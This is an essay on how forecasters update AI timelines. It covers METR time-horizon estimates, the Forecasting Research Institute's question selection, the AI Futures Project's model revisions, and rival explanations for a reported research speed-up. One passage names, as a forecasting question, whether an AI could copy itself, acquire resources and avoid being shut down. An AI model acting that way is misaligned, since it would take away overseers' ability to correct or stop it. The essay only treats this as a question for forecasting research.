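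Even a perfect fit would describe only METR's tasks, not the messier work inside AI companies. Naam calculates from the companies' own data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates based on test scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

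A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast once, by only about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months, without changing its slope. But Naam argues that the gap is growing. If he is right, forecasters should also re-fit the slope to the companies' data. Those data cover less than a year, so a few unusual months could mislead forecasters as easily as a few unusual models could.

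### Questions chosen in advance

Forecasters can also decide beforehand which future events would change their minds most. Suppose a forecaster expects a question to be answered "yes" with probability q, and would then hold forecast a, or forecast b if the answer is "no". The average size of the change, in either direction, is:

expected change = 2 × q × (1 − q) × |a − b|

The best question to track is usually one whose answer is uncertain, even if no single answer would be dramatic. For example, a forecaster might give a 30% chance that AI will replace human researchers by 2029. They think there is a 50% chance that AI will pass some test next year, and would move to 40% if it did and 20% if it didn't. The expected change, up or down, is 10 percentage points. A spectacular event with a 2% chance of happening might raise the same forecast to 90%, but the expected change is only 2.4 points,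 because the event will almost certainly not happen and its absence would lower the forecast by about one point.

The Forecasting Research Institute built a method called conditional trees around this idea. It interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds about the risk from AI, and how later events depended on earlier ones. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. By the institute's measure, which is related to the one above, the average question due to be settled by 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

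Eight people is a small sample, and they had to guess how they would react to events that hadn't happened. Carlsmith found that people are often wrong about that. Still, a ninefold difference suggests that many popular forecasting questions provide little information about what people most want to know.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They spent weeks reading each other's arguments, but neither group moved far towards the other. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being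 shut down. They expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

To use invented numbers, suppose the concerned put the probability at 20%, and would move to 26% after a "yes" or 17% after a "no". The sceptics put it at 0.1%, and would move to 1% or 0.05%. A "yes" would multiply the sceptics' estimate by ten, yet the gap between the groups would grow from 19.9 points to 25, because the concerned would rise by 6 points and the sceptics by only 0.9. A "no" would shrink the gap to about 17 points.

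For these forecasts to be consistent, the concerned must give "yes" a one-in-three chance and the sceptics must give it about 5%. On average across the two outcomes, the concerned should then expect the gap to shrink by about 0.3 percentage points, and the sceptics should expect it to shrink by about 2.5. Each group expects its own forecast to stay the same on average, so any narrowing it expects has to come from the other group. Measuring changes in percentage points also understates how much the sceptics update, since moving from 0.1% to 1% raises the odds about tenfold.

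These questions were mainly about danger, but some of the disagreement was about timing. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included severe harms to humanity other than extinction, the median was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned. Many of the sceptics apparently thought that AI could do great damage but would take much longer to do it than the concerned expected. Questions that resolve by 2030 could not fully settle a disagreement about what happens after 2100.

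In 2025 METR ran a small pilot study that asked forecasters a question much closer to timelines, which was whether AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The median AI expert gave this about a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster about 8%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio will be 2.5 in the experts' favour. By November 2026 METR had estimated a rough doubling in speed at one company, so the question was still open. But a forecaster who had written down in 2025 how to update on a doubling by late 2026 could have made that update immediately.

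The drawback is that people have to think of the right question. In 2023, few would have asked how quickly staff-reported productivity at one company would rise, or how its models would score on a private index. When a result falls close to a threshold, people also argue about whether it was crossed, as they did with Anthropic's.

### Simulating AI research

The AI Futures Project combines several kinds of evidence in a computer model. The model simulates how computing power, human researchers and AI systems produce better AI, and how better AI speeds up the research. The project doesn't know the right value for most inputs, so it gives a range for each and runs the model many times with different values. The spread of arrival dates across the runs is the model's forecast, which each author then adjusts by judgement.

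In the project's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, coding agents start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The forecasts behind the scenario were less definite. The model Lifland used gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. His own median was 2030 because he had added time for mistakes in the model that he couldn't identify.

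In December 2025 the group replaced that model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because its authors now expected AI to speed up research less before it could automate coding completely. Their next revisions all moved the date earlier:

| Revision | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median | Main reason |
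|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Smaller early speed-ups from AI |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, impressive new models |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New ways to estimate the date from productivity and revenue |

Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the April change mostly to re-fitting. They adopted METR's new tasks, added three new models and shortened their estimate of the current doubling time. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time of four months. This cut was a judgement, because measurements of models' time horizons can't show what horizon an Automated Coder needs.

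By August the group was trying to depend less on that finish line. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. The authors now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, meaning here how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the part above 1 keeps doubling:

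time remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. His overall median was half a year earlier, partly because AI's help accelerates progress in the full model.

The result is sensitive to today's uplift. With the same formula, an uplift of 1.2, the upper end of what METR's repeat experiment suggested, would give spring 2029, while an uplift of 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, would give autumn 2027. The forecasters thought this method was still better than relying on time horizons, because they could at least say roughly what uplift would correspond to an Automated Coder.

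They also fitted the leading company's revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in score. Kokotajlo was struck that the estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one person chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

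Lifland and Kokotajlo also check their forecasts by comparing the AI 2027 scenario with reality. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found in February that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had roughly 21 months between its publication and the start of 2027, when coding automation begins to take off. At 65% speed, those 21 months become 32, which moves the beginning of that takeoff to late 2027. By July, with more data, they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, which would move it to mid-2027. The calculation assumes that reality is following the same path more slowly, which may not be true.

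Each author adjusted the model's August output. Brendan Halstead thought it was too confident in giving an Automated Coder a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he lowered these to 60% and 80%. Lifland again added time for unknown mistakes and kept a 10% chance that coding would still not be automated in October 2070.

### What happened in November

Less than three months later, METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Fewer than 4% of the model's runs had reached that level by November, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive inputs.

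Lifland and colleagues responded by conditioning the model, which means keeping only the runs that matched the observation. Fewer than 4% of runs remained, and their median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This method applies Bayes' rule, because inputs that often produce a speed-up of 1.7 are more likely to remain than inputs that rarely do.

The authors also made several simpler extrapolations:

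| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Each point on the capabilities index brings a growing amount of extra uplift | July or December 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can automate keeps rising | Late 2027 |
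| The labour speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The full model gives the earliest date because it includes the further acceleration that AI would cause, and because in a typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May moved the date later, because in most of the runs selected for a speed-up of 1.7 in November, AI's contribution was growing even faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

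The authors all ended up forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, a less extreme conclusion than the filtered model's. According to Zvi, this moved Lifland's median from about 2030 to 2027. The simpler methods support that date, but they aren't independent of one another or of METR's report, since most rely on Anthropic's test scores, its staff's answers or its automation chart.

### When to condition and when to replace

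Conditioning assumes that one of the model's runs is roughly right. If something outside the model caused the acceleration, the runs that remain match the observation for the wrong reason and can be badly wrong about what comes next. An outcome with a 4% chance doesn't prove that the model left something out, since even a sound model would produce about one such surprise in 25 unrelated predictions. The surprise is stronger evidence against the model if another plausible model made the same observation much more likely.

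Suppose a forecaster gives 80% weight to an automation model, in which research speeds up mainly because AI does more of it. The other 20% goes to a rival model, in which a company's measured progress can also jump because it runs more experiments or trains its models on tasks that resemble the tests. Before November, the forecaster put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 at 10% under either model. But the acceleration that METR then reported was more likely under one model than the other, and would mean something different under each.

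| | Automation model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of the reported acceleration | 3% | 30% |
| Weight × chance | 2.4% | 6.0% |
| Weight after | 29% | 71% |
| Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, given the acceleration | 85% | 20% |

A forecaster who only conditions the automation model on the news raises the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 from 10% to 85%. One who also reweights the two models gets 0.29 × 85% + 0.71 × 20%, or about 39%. That is still almost four times the original estimate, but the news also shifts most of the weight to the model in which the probability is only 20% even with the acceleration.

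If the rival model had given the acceleration the same 3% chance, the weights would have stayed at 80% and 20%, and the combined forecast would have been 72%. It would then have been reasonable to keep the automation model and mostly condition it on the acceleration.

Replacing a model doesn't always move the forecast date later. The December 2025 model was slower than its predecessor largely because it assumed smaller early speed-ups from AI, and the November report suggests that those speed-ups were larger than it assumed. An obvious replacement is therefore a model in which AI helps engineers a great deal before it can replace them. If the rival model in the table were of this kind and gave a 70% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, the combined forecast would be 74%. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for their model's failure, including different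 inputs and changes to its structure, but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

A forecaster can test the surviving runs against evidence that wasn't used to select them. In these runs, AI has typically matched a median researcher's taste by September. Halstead mentioned early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on checkable tasks. But in Epoch AI's October test, models were far behind people at inventing a training method. Because the evidence is so mixed, relying on the February date alone seems unwise.

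### Rival explanations

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues in detail for a rival model. He had first written an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, then became less comfortable with it. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. Tadepalli thinks the latter almost certainly grew faster than usual at Anthropic, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments.

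We can use Greenblatt's formula from the previous section to estimate how much this matters. Doubling the computing power for experiments, relative to its trend, would make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. If AI labour alone explained the full 1.9-fold speed-up, it would have to make research staff 4.7 times as fast. With the doubled computing power, it would have to make them only 2.7 times as fast, and AI's own contribution to the pace would be about 1.5 instead of 1.7. That would rule out far fewer runs of the AI Futures Project's model. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who likewise find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

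Tadepalli also doubts the very large productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report. By Greenblatt's formula, a company whose researchers were seven times as fast with AI would rather lose 91% of its computing power for experiments than give up AI. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the best current AI instead of using GPT-5.2, an older model. The median answer was 30%, which implies that the newer AI made them only about 1.3 times as fast as GPT-5.2 did. Their total gain over having no AI must be larger if GPT-5.2 helped at all, so the survey weakens the case for a sevenfold speedup but doesn't establish a total near 1.3.

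Tadepalli sees further evidence in Google DeepMind's recovery. By November, Google's newest models were competing with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company with weaker private models shouldn't have been able to catch up if help from those models now decided who was ahead. He concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on models it hasn't released.

His most important objection is about the step after automated research. In the AI Futures Project's model, going from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats top experts at everything depends mostly on more AI research. Others expect it to depend on things that research can't speed up much, such as collecting data from other kinds of work. METR studied only AI research at Anthropic, so its report has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between these two views.

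Suppose two forecasters accept METR's findings and raise their probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 from 10% to 60%. If that happens, one thinks AI has a 50% chance of surpassing experts at everything before 2028, and the other thinks it has a 10% chance. The first forecaster's overall probability of that later milestone rises from 5% to 30%, and the second's rises from 1% to 6%. Both forecasts are six times higher, so the first's is still five times the second's. To narrow that gap, they would need evidence from outside AI research, such as how quickly AI improves at work that companies can't easily check.
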